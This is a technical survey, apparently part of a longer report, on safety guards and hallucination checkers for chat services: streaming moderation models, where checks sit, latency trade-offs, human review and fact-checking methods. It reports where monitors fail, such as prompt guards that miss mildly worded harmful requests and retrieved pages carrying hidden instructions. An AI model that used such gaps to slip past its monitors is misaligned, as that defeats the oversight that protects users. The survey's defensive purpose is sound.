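Image guards have the same trouble with changing policies as text guards. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tested them under five policies, and Llama Guard scored 100 under one and 0 under three others, which suggests it gave much the same verdict whatever the policy allowed. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests this by showing a model the same image under two policies that require opposite decisions, and gives credit only if both answers are right. It also measures speed, because an accurate guard may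 still be too slow to use while someone waits for an image.

For video, a system can check sampled frames as images and the soundtrack as text. Sampling saves computation but can miss a brief scene, and single frames may not reveal an action that unfolds over several seconds. OpenAI checks output from its image generator and its video model, Sora 2, step by step and blocks unsafe results in real time.

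## Where the check sits and what happens when it fires

A provider can run a detector on the user's request, on the material the model consults or on the answer. An early check leaves more time to act but is based on less information. Suppose someone asks a chat service, "How much paracetamol is an overdose?" The question might come from a parent whose child has swallowed some tablets, a novelist or a person considering suicide. The service searches the web, and the model reasons about the results and writes a reply.

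### Five places to check

A check on the prompt covers the user's words and earlier messages but not the reply, which might give a poison helpline's number or a lethal dose. Developers disagree about how to handle requests that could lead to either. In its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the Qwen team found that test sets differ more in how they label prompts than in how they label answers. The team suspects that some developers aim to stop risky requests before they reach the model, while others let borderline ones through and expect the model to answer safely.

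Prompt checks also tend to catch requests that the model would have refused anyway. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested four guards on 647 requests, each worded at three levels of bluntness, with the guards set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary chats. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the bluntest versions and 15% of the mildest, but the model answered more of the mild ones. Of 344 requests, the best guard passed 153 in a wording that the model answered, and Llama Guard 3 passed 321. A provider that relies on a prompt check gets less protection than the guard's overall score suggests, because the guard and the model tend to miss the same requests.

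A check on search results runs on the source text before the model paraphrases it. It can drop a forum post that describes a suicide method, or a page with hidden instructions for the model, either of which might leave no recognisable trace in the answer. But it can't predict which passages the model will use. If it dropped every page that mentioned overdoses, it would also remove hospitals' advice on treating them.

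Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some services display it. A check on the reasoning covers plans and rejected drafts that don't appear in the answer. For example, a model might calculate a dangerous dose and then give only emergency advice. If the reasoning stays hidden, that is a good outcome and the service shouldn't block it. But if users can read the reasoning, it is output like any other text, and it shows them the dose even though the answer leaves it out.

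A check that runs while the model is writing can stop the answer partway, but it has to judge the answer from only the part written so far. A check on the finished answer covers the whole text, including a warning in the last paragraph or harmless-looking steps that together make up dangerous instructions. But by then the user has either waited for the whole answer or already read it.

### Delay or exposure

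*From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this choice as one between leaking harmful text and delaying every answer. For example, a model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 12 seconds for a 600-token answer. Suppose a violation begins at token 210 and the detector recognises it immediately. A guard model takes 0.1 seconds to read the text so far, and a classifier that scores single tokens takes 0.01 seconds per token.

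| Arrangement | First text appears | Harmless answer complete | Violating tokens shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the full answer, then release it | 12.1 s | 12.1 s | 0 |
| Release at once, check the full answer at the end | 0.02 s | 12 s | 391 |
| Check every 50 tokens, then release them | 1.1 s | 12.1 s | 0 |
| Release at once, check every 50 tokens | 0.02 s | 12 s | 46 |
| Check every token, then release it | 0.03 s | 12.01 s | 0 |
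| Release at once, check every token | 0.02 s | 12 s | 1 |

Holding the full answer until it has been checked is a poor choice for long replies, because a user who sees an empty screen for 12 seconds may leave. Releasing everything and checking at the end is worse for illegal content. The service can withdraw the answer, as some Chinese apps visibly do, but by then the user has had almost eight seconds to read the violation or take a screenshot. Checking 50 tokens at a time before release delays the start by about one second, and the user sees nothing that the detector recognises in time.

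The delay stays small only if the guard works while the model writes the next piece. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, give the total time for an answer of $N$ tokens in $M$ pieces, written at $v$ tokens a second, with a check that takes $D$ seconds:

$$T = \frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\max\left(0,\ D - \frac{N}{Mv}\right) + D$$

The middle term is zero when the check takes less time than writing a piece. In the example, a check takes 0.1 seconds and a piece takes one second, so the total is 12.1 seconds. If the model paused for each of the 12 checks, the total would be 13.2 seconds.

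More frequent checks also need more computation if the guard rereads the answer from the beginning each time. For a 600-token answer, a single check at the end reads 600 tokens, while checking every 50 tokens means reading 3,900. Checking at every token would mean reading about 180,000. Per-token checking is therefore practical only with a detector that stores its earlier computation and processes each new token once.

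Keyword filters have a similar problem, because a forbidden phrase can be split between two pieces. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a pattern matcher that stores partial matches and checks each piece before releasing it. It made the same decisions as a full rescan in all 101,653 test cases. On 16,384 characters, released 64 at a time, it took 30 milliseconds, compared with 97 for rescanning. The matcher withholds only the piece that completes a pattern, so the user may already have seen the beginning of the phrase. It also treats all characters outside the basic English set as the same symbol, so a Chinese provider would have to adapt it.

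### Scoring every token with Qwen3Guard

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is a language model with two classification heads, which are small added layers that turn the model's internal state into probabilities. One head classifies the prompt once it is complete. The other classifies the answer after every token, using the same three safety ratings as the generative version. The guard generates no text, and its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the answer.

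To train it, the Qwen team needed to find the token at which each bad answer became unsafe or controversial. The team cut the answers off after each token and had several models continue them. A token became the boundary if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a separate model judged the text up to that point to be unsafe on its own. The second condition matters because a model can continue even a harmless opening in an unsafe way. The team labeled everything from the boundary on as unsafe or controversial.

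A single odd score does not stop an answer. The guard acts only when two tokens in a row look bad, which means that a service must hold back one extra token if it wants to withhold both. Without such a rule, frequent checking would cause many false alarms. If each check wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

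$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each check has a probability $p$ of 0.5% of raising a false flag, the chance of at least one false flag is about 6% for 12 checks and 95% for 600. Requiring two flags in a row would reduce the 95% to about 1.5%. Real errors are not independent, since a guard that misreads one token will probably misread the next, so the rule helps less than this calculation implies.

The loss of accuracy is modest in most tests. The largest streaming model averaged an F1 of 81.1 on English answers and 85.0 on Chinese ones, between two and three points below the version that reads the whole answer. But on Chinese political content, F1 fell from 85.3 to 70.5 in loose mode, which treats controversial text as safe, while it stayed at about 90 in strict mode. A service in China that wants to check text as it appears therefore has another reason to choose strict mode.

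In about 86% of 813 unsafe answers, the first token the guard flagged was in the sentence that people had marked as the first unsafe one. Reasoning was harder for the guard because it is informal and loosely structured. In a second set, where the model's reasoning came before its answer, the guard detected the problem within 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases. At 50 tokens a second, 128 tokens take about two and a half seconds, which is a long time if the service displays the reasoning as the model writes it.

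### Waiting for a sentence

Each time the model finishes a short piece of text, SentGuard checks everything written so far and then releases the new piece. During the check, the model writes the next piece into a hidden buffer. Each check took 36 milliseconds on average. For 160-token answers split into 16 pieces, checking added 36 milliseconds in total at writing speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, while pausing the model for each check would have added 576 milliseconds.

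Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within the first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.4% of safe answers at some point. Streaming Qwen3Guard caught about 70% and wrongly flagged 9.3% on the same sets. But a "sentence" here can end at a comma and averages only ten tokens. The count also starts at the beginning of the answer, not where the harm begins, so the catch rate partly reflects how early the test answers become unsafe and is less informative about violations that appear late in a long answer.

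On complete answers, SentGuard averaged an F1 of 88.7 across five test sets, compared with 88.5 for the version of Qwen3Guard that reviews full answers. SentGuard's lead comes from the one set that Yu and colleagues built, and Qwen3Guard is about half a point ahead on the other four. SentGuard therefore loses little accuracy in exchange for earlier detection.

Much of SentGuard's advantage comes from training on unfinished answers. On one test set, this training raised the share of unsafe answers caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%. Guards trained only on complete answers can do badly on fragments. On SentGuard's own test set, the full-answer version of Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 45% of safe answers at some point in the stream, though its F1 on the complete answers was 95.3. Good published scores therefore don't guarantee that a guard will work on a stream.

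### Forecasting where an answer is going

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka et al., 2026) presents StreamGuard, which estimates how harmful the rest of an answer is likely to be. A guard that looks for a violation in the existing text may find none yet in the opening "To build a bomb, first you must". StreamGuard should give that opening a high score because most continuations would be harmful.

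The training target comes from sampling. For each partial answer, four models write four continuations each, and Qwen3Guard scores the completed texts. The target is the average:

$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{m=1}^{16} O_m$$

where $O_m$ is the harm score of continuation $m$, from 0 to 1. An opening such as "The" gets a low target, since it usually leads to something harmless. Because Qwen3Guard supplies the scores, StreamGuard learns Qwen3Guard's idea of harm along with its mistakes.

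On the same 813 unsafe answers, the largest StreamGuard acted by the end of the first unsafe sentence in 92.6% of cases, acted late in 2.5% and missed 4.9%. The comparable streaming Qwen3Guard acted in time in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. But the first sentence was already unsafe in 91% of these answers, so this test also provides little evidence about violations deep in a long reply. On six sets of answers, StreamGuard averaged an F1 of 81.9, against 80.4 for the streaming Qwen3Guard and 83.6 for its full-answer version, so forecasting seems to recover almost half of the accuracy that streaming loses.

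How a developer combines the 16 scores affects the trade-off between timely detection and false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues used the worst continuation instead of the average, timely detection rose to 95.1%, but false alarms on safe answers that resembled unsafe requests rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. A filter that acts on a forecast can also stop an answer before it has broken any rule, which makes the decision harder to explain to a user who complains.

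StreamGuard is fast enough for live use. Its versions took 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision on a high-end graphics processor, less than the 9.8 milliseconds the smaller of two chat models needed to write a token.

Li and colleagues adjust a streaming check more simply, by choosing how many flagged tokens it takes to end an answer. Requiring more keeps a few mistaken flags from stopping it, but also lets violations run longer. Their monitor reached an F1 above 0.95 after reading an average of 18% of each answer, which would be about 108 tokens of the 600-token example.

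### Blocking an answer that declines

A model that replies "I can't help you plan an overdose, but you can talk to someone now" has handled the request well. A keyword filter or topic classifier may still block the reply because it mentions overdose. If the service then shows a stock refusal, the user still gets a refusal but no longer sees the offer of help.

Streaming makes over-blocking more likely, because a word that looks harmful can arrive before the words that show it is harmless. In *FreoStream*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a guard that stops at "how to overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. They measured over-blocking on four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, with GPT-4o writing the answers. The smallest Qwen3Guard wrongly blocked 26.2% when it read only the prompt, 17.1% when it read the prompt and the full answer, and 28.4% when it scored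 each token. The largest streaming version wrongly blocked 11.4%. Ordinary requests would cause fewer false alarms, but the comparison suggests that a small guard relies heavily on context.

In FreoStream, when the streaming guard flags a token, a second version of the same small model predicts how the text will continue, reasons about the text and its predicted continuation together, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the answer only if both checks judge it unsafe. This reduced over-blocking from 28.4% to 7.2%, and removing the second check raised it to 28.7%. The second check runs while the chat model continues to write, so a service still has to decide whether to hold back the flagged text until the second verdict arrives.

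Training can address the problem more directly. SentGuard's instructions tell it to judge only the reply, not the user's question. Its training data label refusals as safe, along with discussions of dangerous subjects that give no practical help in doing harm. A provider can also test for this mistake by running its own model's refusals through the filter and counting how many it blocks.

### Choosing a response

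When a detector flags an answer, the service needs a rule for what to do. If the content is plainly illegal, the service should stop the answer and withhold the text. It should remove any part already on the screen, since half a set of instructions may still be useful to someone. It should also delete the text from the conversation history it gives the model, or the next reply may build on it.

A fixed message is the safest replacement because the provider has approved every word in advance, but it cannot respond to the user's circumstances. A parent who asks about paracetamol and receives "Let's talk about something else" has lost time in a possible emergency. For a few subjects, such as self-harm and poisoning, the provider can prepare messages that include emergency advice.

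When the check fires, the system can have the model regenerate the flagged text. The Qwen team tested this with CARE, which holds a buffer of 40 tokens. When the guard finds a problem, CARE goes back and steers the model towards a safer continuation, with up to five retries. On a test made up mostly of harmful prompts, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, and the team's quality score rose from 50.0 to 66.4. Users waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens a second. When the model reasoned first, the share of safe answers reached only 72.0%.

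Regeneration therefore suits borderline requests that have a good answer, such as the question about paracetamol. A request for separatist propaganda has no acceptable answer, so retrying only uses more computing and makes it more likely that a bad output gets past the guard. The service also has to check each new attempt and show a fixed message if they all fail.

Correction suits false statements when the check has a reliable source to correct them from. In the earlier example of the ultrasound scan, software could replace the model's range of weeks with the one in the document. Correction rarely works for illegal content, because removing one sentence from a call to violence leaves the rest of the call. However, the filter can mask a violation that is easy to isolate, such as an identity card number.

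If the check flags a sentence as doubtful but no better answer is available, the system can attach a warning to it or have the model respond "I don't know." The warning also helps meet the duty to warn that the Hangzhou court described, but it can't make illegal content acceptable.

Timing matters less for most doubtful facts, which a service can release and check afterwards. A wrong opening year for a museum does little harm if the service corrects it three seconds later. But a user may act on a wrong dose of medicine straight away, so the service should hold that part of the answer until the check is complete.

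Referring an output to a human reviewer suits cases where the software is unsure and a mistake would be serious. Yu and colleagues recommend it for high-risk fields, alongside checks on inputs and on the tools a model may use. Few users will wait for a reviewer, so the service needs to show something in the meantime, usually a fixed message.

### What human reviewers can do

On a social network, a moderator can remove a post before most people have seen it. A chat answer normally has one reader, who receives it within seconds, so human reviewers can seldom stop a violation from being seen. They can still find out what the filter got wrong and prevent it from happening again.

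Sampling is the main way to find violations that the filter missed, because users who wanted a forbidden answer will not report it. If one answer in 10,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Reviewers therefore also need to sample answers on risky subjects, answers that scored just below the threshold, and answers on which two detectors disagreed. Chats can contain medical or family secrets, so the provider should remove names and limit who can read the chats.

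Appeals reveal when a filter has wrongly blocked an answer. Someone who asked about the 1911 Revolution and received a stock refusal has a reason to complain. The reviewer can judge the complaint only if the service has kept the blocked answer and a record of what triggered the filter. By the time the reviewer decides, the user may no longer need the answer, but correcting the rule helps the next person who asks. Complaints from people outside the conversation also matter, especially about defamation, because a user who read a false accusation about someone else may have believed it.

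After a serious failure, reviewers can search the logs for similar answers, add a temporary block and prepare the report that Article 14 requires. They should test a new keyword on harmless answers before deploying it, because a hastily added phrase can block news reports about the same incident. Confirmed errors, including wrongly blocked refusals, then become training examples for the detector.

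Human judgment is an imperfect standard. The Qwen team found that annotators agreed poorly on the exact token at which an answer became unsafe. The team asked them to mark the first unsafe sentence instead, but still had to discard answers with inconsistent marks. An appeals queue will also contain many borderline cases, like the Bluesky posts on which people agreed poorly. Two independent reviewers, with a third to settle disputes, are justified when a decision will change a rule.

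The queue can make reviewers less accurate. In the earlier example of two chained detectors, only about one flagged answer in eight was a real violation. Someone who reads such a queue all day mostly clears false alarms and occasionally reads descriptions of abuse or suicide. Under these conditions, reviewers are likely to tire and to defer to the machine, two problems that Russinovich and colleagues describe. Shorter shifts on disturbing material would reduce the strain. Hiding the detector's verdict until the reviewer has decided would make deference less likely, and mixing in answers with known labels would show when a reviewer's attention is slipping.

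## Checking answers for false statements

Suppose a chat app wrongly tells a student that a college in Kunming has a second campus in Dali. A filter can detect a call to violence from its wording, but to catch this error it has to compare the sentence with something else. The four main methods use documents that the service supplies, a web search, further answers from the same model, or the model's internal calculations.

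Researchers developed these methods mainly in 2023 and 2024, and some of the high scores from that period came from flawed tests. HaluEval, a popular test set from 2023, contains false answers that ChatGPT wrote on request. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found that comparing the answers' wording alone separated false answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.98. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One detector scored 0.96 on HaluEval but only 0.62 when a model wrote its own answers to the questions.

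Test sets also define hallucination differently, and some label single phrases while others label whole answers. *Mycelium* (2026) warns that these differences make scores hard to compare across sets. The most useful evaluations use mistakes that models made in the ordinary course of answering.

### Comparing an answer with supplied documents

If the app has the college's admissions brochure, a second language model can compare the answer with it. For each sentence, this judge decides whether the brochure supports it, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. If the brochure lists only the Kunming campus, the sentence about Dali fails the check.

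The method checks whether an answer is faithful to the documents, so it is a reliable test of truth only when the documents are correct, current and complete. If an old brochure still lists a campus that has closed, an answer that repeats the mistake will pass. A true answer that mentions a real campus will fail if the brochure leaves that campus out.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested this method on 3,224 answers that three models wrote from reference documents. Up to six people labelled each answer, sentence by sentence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge without special training, flagged 82% of the answers that contained a hallucination, and 60% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it also flagged about 29% of the faithful answers.

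Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. But the test is hard for people too. A single trained annotator was right only about 77% of the time. Chen and colleagues also chose questions where a model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, so the set contains more errors than ordinary traffic would.

Long documents made every detector worse. The judge's F1 fell from 0.71 on documents under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000. The F1 of a smaller model that Chen and colleagues had trained for the task fell from 0.73 to 0.50. The same trained model had scored 0.996 on HaluEval, so that score was a poor guide to how well it detects real mistakes. A provider can shorten the documents before the check, but this may cut the sentence that would have exposed the error.

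*HalluScan* (2026) points out that a judge model can also hallucinate. If the judge was trained on the same web pages as the chat model, it may accept a campus in Dali based on that training and overlook the brochure. Using a judge from a different developer reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Splitting an answer into claims and searching for each

When the service has no suitable document, software can look for evidence itself. FActScore, published in 2023, broke biographies into short facts and measured how many a reliable source supported. SAFE, from 2024, extended the idea to other subjects and used web search. A typical checker now works in five steps:

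1. Split the answer into claims that can each be true or false.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It opened in 2019" becomes "The college's Dali campus opened in 2019".
3. Drop opinions and other claims that nobody can check.
4. Search for evidence on each remaining claim.
5. Have a language model decide whether the evidence supports the claim.

Splitting usually works. *VetScore* (2026), which checks long answers about animal health, describes a manual review of 120 passages, of which eleven had problems, mostly minor. In five the meaning had shifted slightly, three were not fully split, two contained a reference that the software had not resolved, and one produced a claim with no useful content. Dropping claims can do more damage, because discarded claims reach the user unchecked. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), critics of SAFE found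 that its relevance step threw out many checkable claims. The critics' own tool, VeriScore, extracts only checkable claims and takes neighbouring sentences into account.

The search step works only if the web contains the evidence and the evidence is right. No pages describe an invented campus, so the checker has to count a lack of evidence against a claim, including true claims that few people have written about. A search for a popular misconception finds plenty of pages that support it, so the checker can wrongly accept it.

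*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several checkers on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers with human labels. The table shows how many unsupported claims each checker wrongly passed. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker that passes everything scores badly.

| Checker | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims passed | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
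| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |

Even the best checker accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, mainly because language models tend to accept plausible statements. The 8-billion-parameter model underlying EAVer accepted 90% of them before Zheng and colleagues trained it. They trained it to group claims about the same subject, search only when it was unsure about a group, and keep a short summary of its findings for later claims. This cut the number of searches by about 80% compared with the older checker that searched least, which matters to a service that would have to pay for searches on every answer.

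Claude Opus 4.8 did well on the first test set without any search, presumably because it had already learned many of the facts. On a second test set, it accepted 69% of the unsupported claims, more than any of the search-based checkers did. A large model's memory is therefore an unreliable substitute for evidence, and it cannot cover events after training.

### What one long answer does to a good checker

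Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, two of them false. The checker has 75% recall, so it catches three false claims in four, and it wrongly flags 5% of correct claims. If its errors are independent, the chance that it catches both false claims is

$$0.75^2 \approx 0.56$$

and the chance that it flags at least one of the 18 correct claims is

$$1 - 0.95^{18} \approx 0.60$$

In answers with two false claims, the checker flags both and nothing else only 22% of the time. It raises an average of 1.5 correct flags and 0.9 mistaken ones per answer, so users will often find that a flagged sentence was true. If the checker had EAVer's miss rate of 36%, its chance of catching both false claims would fall from 56% to 41%.

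In practice, a checker's errors tend to cluster. A checker that accepts the claim that the Dali campus exists will probably also accept its opening date. Clustering raises the chance of catching both false claims, to as much as 75% if the checker always catches or misses them together, and it concentrates false alarms in fewer answers. But when the checker fails, the user may receive a whole paragraph of invented claims with no flag.

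Research reports are even harder to check, because a claim may combine findings from several papers. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written reports in their own fields, and hid test claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five were unsupported, so someone who rejected them all would have scored 80%. The specialists evidently accepted too many unsupported claims, much as the language models did.

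The specialists did far better when reviewing a dispute than when checking claims unaided. Huang and colleagues had AI agents challenge the existing labels with evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the stronger case. After four rounds, their accuracy on the test claims reached 90.9%. This is a good reason for providers to show their human reviewers the evidence for and against a claim.

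The team's checking agent reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and then queries each one in detail. Its accuracy was 27.5 percentage points higher than SAFE's. The agent also uses sources that the report doesn't cite, because a check of citations alone would pass a claim that matches an outdated or disputed paper.

### Sampling answers and measuring disagreement

A service can also test an answer without outside evidence by asking the model the same question several times. The answers should agree if the model has learned the fact, but they may differ if it is guessing, as DeepSeek-V3's did when Kalai and colleagues asked it for a birthday. SelfCheckGPT introduced this approach for language models in 2023.

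Differences in wording get in the way, since "in Dali" and "the campus is in Dali City" are different strings with the same meaning. Semantic entropy, which researchers at Oxford developed in 2023 and 2024, solves this by grouping answers by meaning. Two answers go into the same group if each one implies the other, according to a model trained to recognise implication. The entropy is then

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

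where $p_c$ is the share of answers in group $c$.

Suppose the app answers ten times. Five answers put the second campus in Dali, three put it in Lijiang and two say that the college has no second campus. With natural logarithms,

$$H = -(0.5 \ln 0.5 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 1.03$$

If nine answers had been Dali and one Lijiang, the entropy would be 0.33. It would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing, and about 2.30, the maximum, if each meant something different. The provider chooses a threshold and treats answers as doubtful when the entropy is above it.

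The method takes a lot of computation. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) puts the usual requirement at 5 to 20 generated answers per question. Li and colleagues' survey describes a related method that takes less computation and reverses the question. Software asks the model which college has a campus in Dali and checks whether the model names the college from the original question. But a model may retrieve a fact when asked in one direction and fail to retrieve it in the other.

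Both techniques rely on false answers varying from one sample to the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is for a correct answer given every time.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats consistently. For each general-knowledge or science question, they collected the model's most probable answer and 15 random samples. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Across four models, semantic entropy separated other errors from correct answers well, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but its AUROCs for self-consistent errors were between 0.36 and 0.54. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the false answers generally looked more trustworthy than the correct ones.

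In larger models, a greater share of errors are self-consistent. As the Qwen and Llama models grew, unstable errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Sampling therefore works best on the errors that larger models already make less often. The study used models from 2024 and questions with short answers, so the exact proportions in a current chat service will differ.

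Long answers are harder to check by comparing versions, because two versions of a five-paragraph answer will differ somewhere even when every important fact is right. A 2025 study of internal probes used an adapted version of semantic entropy as a baseline. The baseline caught only 26% to 39% of invented details in long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, while wrongly flagging 10% of the correct ones.

### Reading signals inside the model

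As a model writes, every layer of the network computes a long list of numbers for each token. Work from 2023 onwards showed that these numbers often differ between true and false statements. A probe is a small classifier that learns the difference from labelled examples. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), the source of that comparison, describes a probe that gives each token a probability of belonging to an invented name, date, place or citation. The probe uses the same type of formula as Iris Content Guard, but applies it to every token as the model writes. In the example, the probability should jump at the word "Dali". The probe adds almost nothing to the computation needed to write the answer, and a service can act on the result before the sentence is finished.

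Obeso and colleagues got labels by having Claude Sonnet 4 look up the details in thousands of long answers. Their best probe also slightly adjusts the model itself. On Llama 3.3 70B, it caught 72% of invented details in answers to factual questions and 71% in medical answers, at the same 10% false positive rate. On short trivia questions, it caught 95%. Probes trained only on short answers did markedly worse on long ones, so good results on trivia don't reliably predict performance on the long answers that chat services often give.

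A false positive rate of 10% is high for this purpose, because an answer with 30 correct names and dates would get about three mistaken flags. The labels were also imperfect. When the team planted errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

The probe detects invented things, so it can miss a false relationship between real ones. If the college and Dali University both exist, the claim that one owns the other contains no invented name. Obeso and colleagues found that their probes sometimes catch broader errors, including wrong answers to mathematics problems, but did not design them for that.

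Hussain and Kantarcioglu got less encouraging results when they compared 22 detectors, most of which used internal signals. On HaluBench, where an automated judge had labelled freely written answers, the two best types of trained probe reached an AUROC of 0.91. On RAGTruth, where experts had labelled answers written from documents, those probes scored about 0.47, slightly worse than chance. One other detector scored 0.78 on RAGTruth, and the rest scored between 0.39 and 0.57. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also write that no method exceeded 0.57, which contradicts the 0.78 in their results, so that score needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

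One explanation is that the answers in RAGTruth came from older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while the detectors read the internal state of a different model. Another is that errors in using a document leave weaker traces in a model's internal state than errors of memory. Either way, a probe that works on invented names may be useless for checking whether an answer follows a source document.

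Self-consistent errors also weaken probes, though less than they weaken semantic entropy. In the study by Tan and colleagues, probes trained on the same kind of question scored between 0.75 and 0.86 on these errors. This rose to between 0.81 and 0.93 when the score also used a probe on the internal state of a second model that had read the first one's answer. Different models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which one Qwen model repeated an error, a larger Llama model repeated the same error on only 9.6%. On those questions, neither model can supply the correction, so the checker needs outside evidence.

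Only someone who runs the model can install a probe. A company that sends its users' questions to another firm's closed model receives text and perhaps a few probabilities, so it has to check answers using documents, searches or repeated sampling.

### Policies written as logic

Some answers concern a company's own rules, such as when a customer can get a refund. The company can translate these rules into formal logic and use a program called a solver to check answers against them. Amazon Web Services sells such a tool, called Automated Reasoning checks.

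Take an airline that refunds a ticket only if the customer cancels at least 24 hours before departure and the fare is not promotional. Let $R$ mean that the ticket is refundable, $h$ the hours left before departure and $P$ that the fare is promotional. The rule is

$$R \leftrightarrow (h \geq 24 \land \lnot P)$$

A customer with a promotional ticket asks about cancelling 30 hours ahead, and the chatbot promises a refund. A language model translates the conversation into $h = 30$, $P$ true and $R$ true. The solver finds that these statements cannot all be true under the rule, so the service blocks or corrects the promise. If the customer had not mentioned the type of fare, the solver would find that the rule allowed either a refund or no refund, and the chatbot should ask which fare the customer has.

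Unlike the other checks in this section, the solver's step is certain. Its result doesn't depend on how often the chatbot repeats a mistake or how plausible the mistake sounds. However, the guarantee covers only the logic. If the company left an exception out of the rule, or if the language model interprets "the day before" as 24 hours when the customer meant 15, the solver will reach a valid conclusion from wrong premises.

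The method suits subjects with explicit, stable rules, such as benefit eligibility, leave entitlements and maximum doses. It can't check a biography or a news summary, because nobody has written the world's facts as a complete set of rules. Even within a suitable subject, a person has to decide what words such as "reasonable" or "exceptional" mean before anyone can encode them. A general chat app would therefore use the method for at most a small fraction of its answers.

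### Evidence in Chinese

Most published evaluations of these detectors use English. The Chinese evidence is more about how often models make mistakes than how well software catches them.

*C-FAITH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an automated system instead of human annotators to create 60,702 Chinese questions and answers from 1,399 documents, and tested 16 language models on them. *警惕AI“信口开河”* (roughly, "Beware of AI making things up"; Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 37 Chinese and American models, carried out at the University of Hong Kong. Some questions contained a false premise, such as a complaint about an iPhone that the user claimed to have owned in 2000, seven years before the first one went on sale. In response, one model recommended an "iPhone 2" from 2001.

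All 37 models scored lower on facts than on faithfulness, which is how well they followed instructions and supplied text. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro, the best Chinese model in the test, scored 57 out of 100 on facts and 88 on faithfulness, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 49 and 80. The faithfulness questions included formatting tasks, such as using the word for "tree" exactly three times, so that score doesn't only measure how well a model uses supplied text. Newer models have replaced most of those in the test, but the gap still suggests that a Chinese service would gain more from giving its model good documents than from relying on what the model learned in training.

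Li and colleagues add an example that most detectors would handle only in part. A user asked about the literary achievements of Qu Yuan, a poet of the ancient state of Chu, and whether he had fought in the wars by which Qin unified China. The model called him a military strategist who had led Qin to victory. A search would expose the false history but not the failure to answer the question about poetry. Each method in their survey targets one type of hallucination, and answers that combine several remain difficult.

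A Chinese provider can't assume that any of the English detection rates will hold for Chinese text, because search results, name formats and the implication models used in semantic entropy differ between languages.

### Retrieval before the answer and checks after it

The company in the Hangzhou campus case used retrieval-augmented generation to improve accuracy. This technique makes errors less likely but does not check whether a particular answer is true.

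Web search greatly reduces false statements but does not eliminate them. *HalluHard* (2026) tested models in 950 multi-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and in more than 30% with it. The questions were deliberately hard, and newer models may do better. Li and colleagues describe how errors can occur despite retrieval. The retrieved documents may be irrelevant, omit the crucial fact or contradict one another, or the model may misstate a correct document.

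Checking the finished answer against the retrieved document can catch misstatements. If retrieval left 30 wrong answers in 100 and a checker caught 75% of them, seven or eight would remain. But retrieval and checking often rely on the same source. If that source is an outdated brochure, the check will miss the error. For important claims, the checker should run its own search or use a second source.

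Retrieval also reduces the work of checking, because software can compare an answer directly with the retrieved document instead of searching the web for each claim. A service that tracks which passage supports each sentence can show users that passage too.

### Correcting, abstaining and warning

A checker can also correct the answer. *From Detection to Diagnosis* (2026) describes one that gives a pass or fail verdict, explains it, lists the false passages and returns a corrected answer. The corrected answer is also model output and can contain a new error, so the service should check it too. Correction is riskier when the only sign of a possible error is high semantic entropy or a probe's score, because neither gives the correct information.

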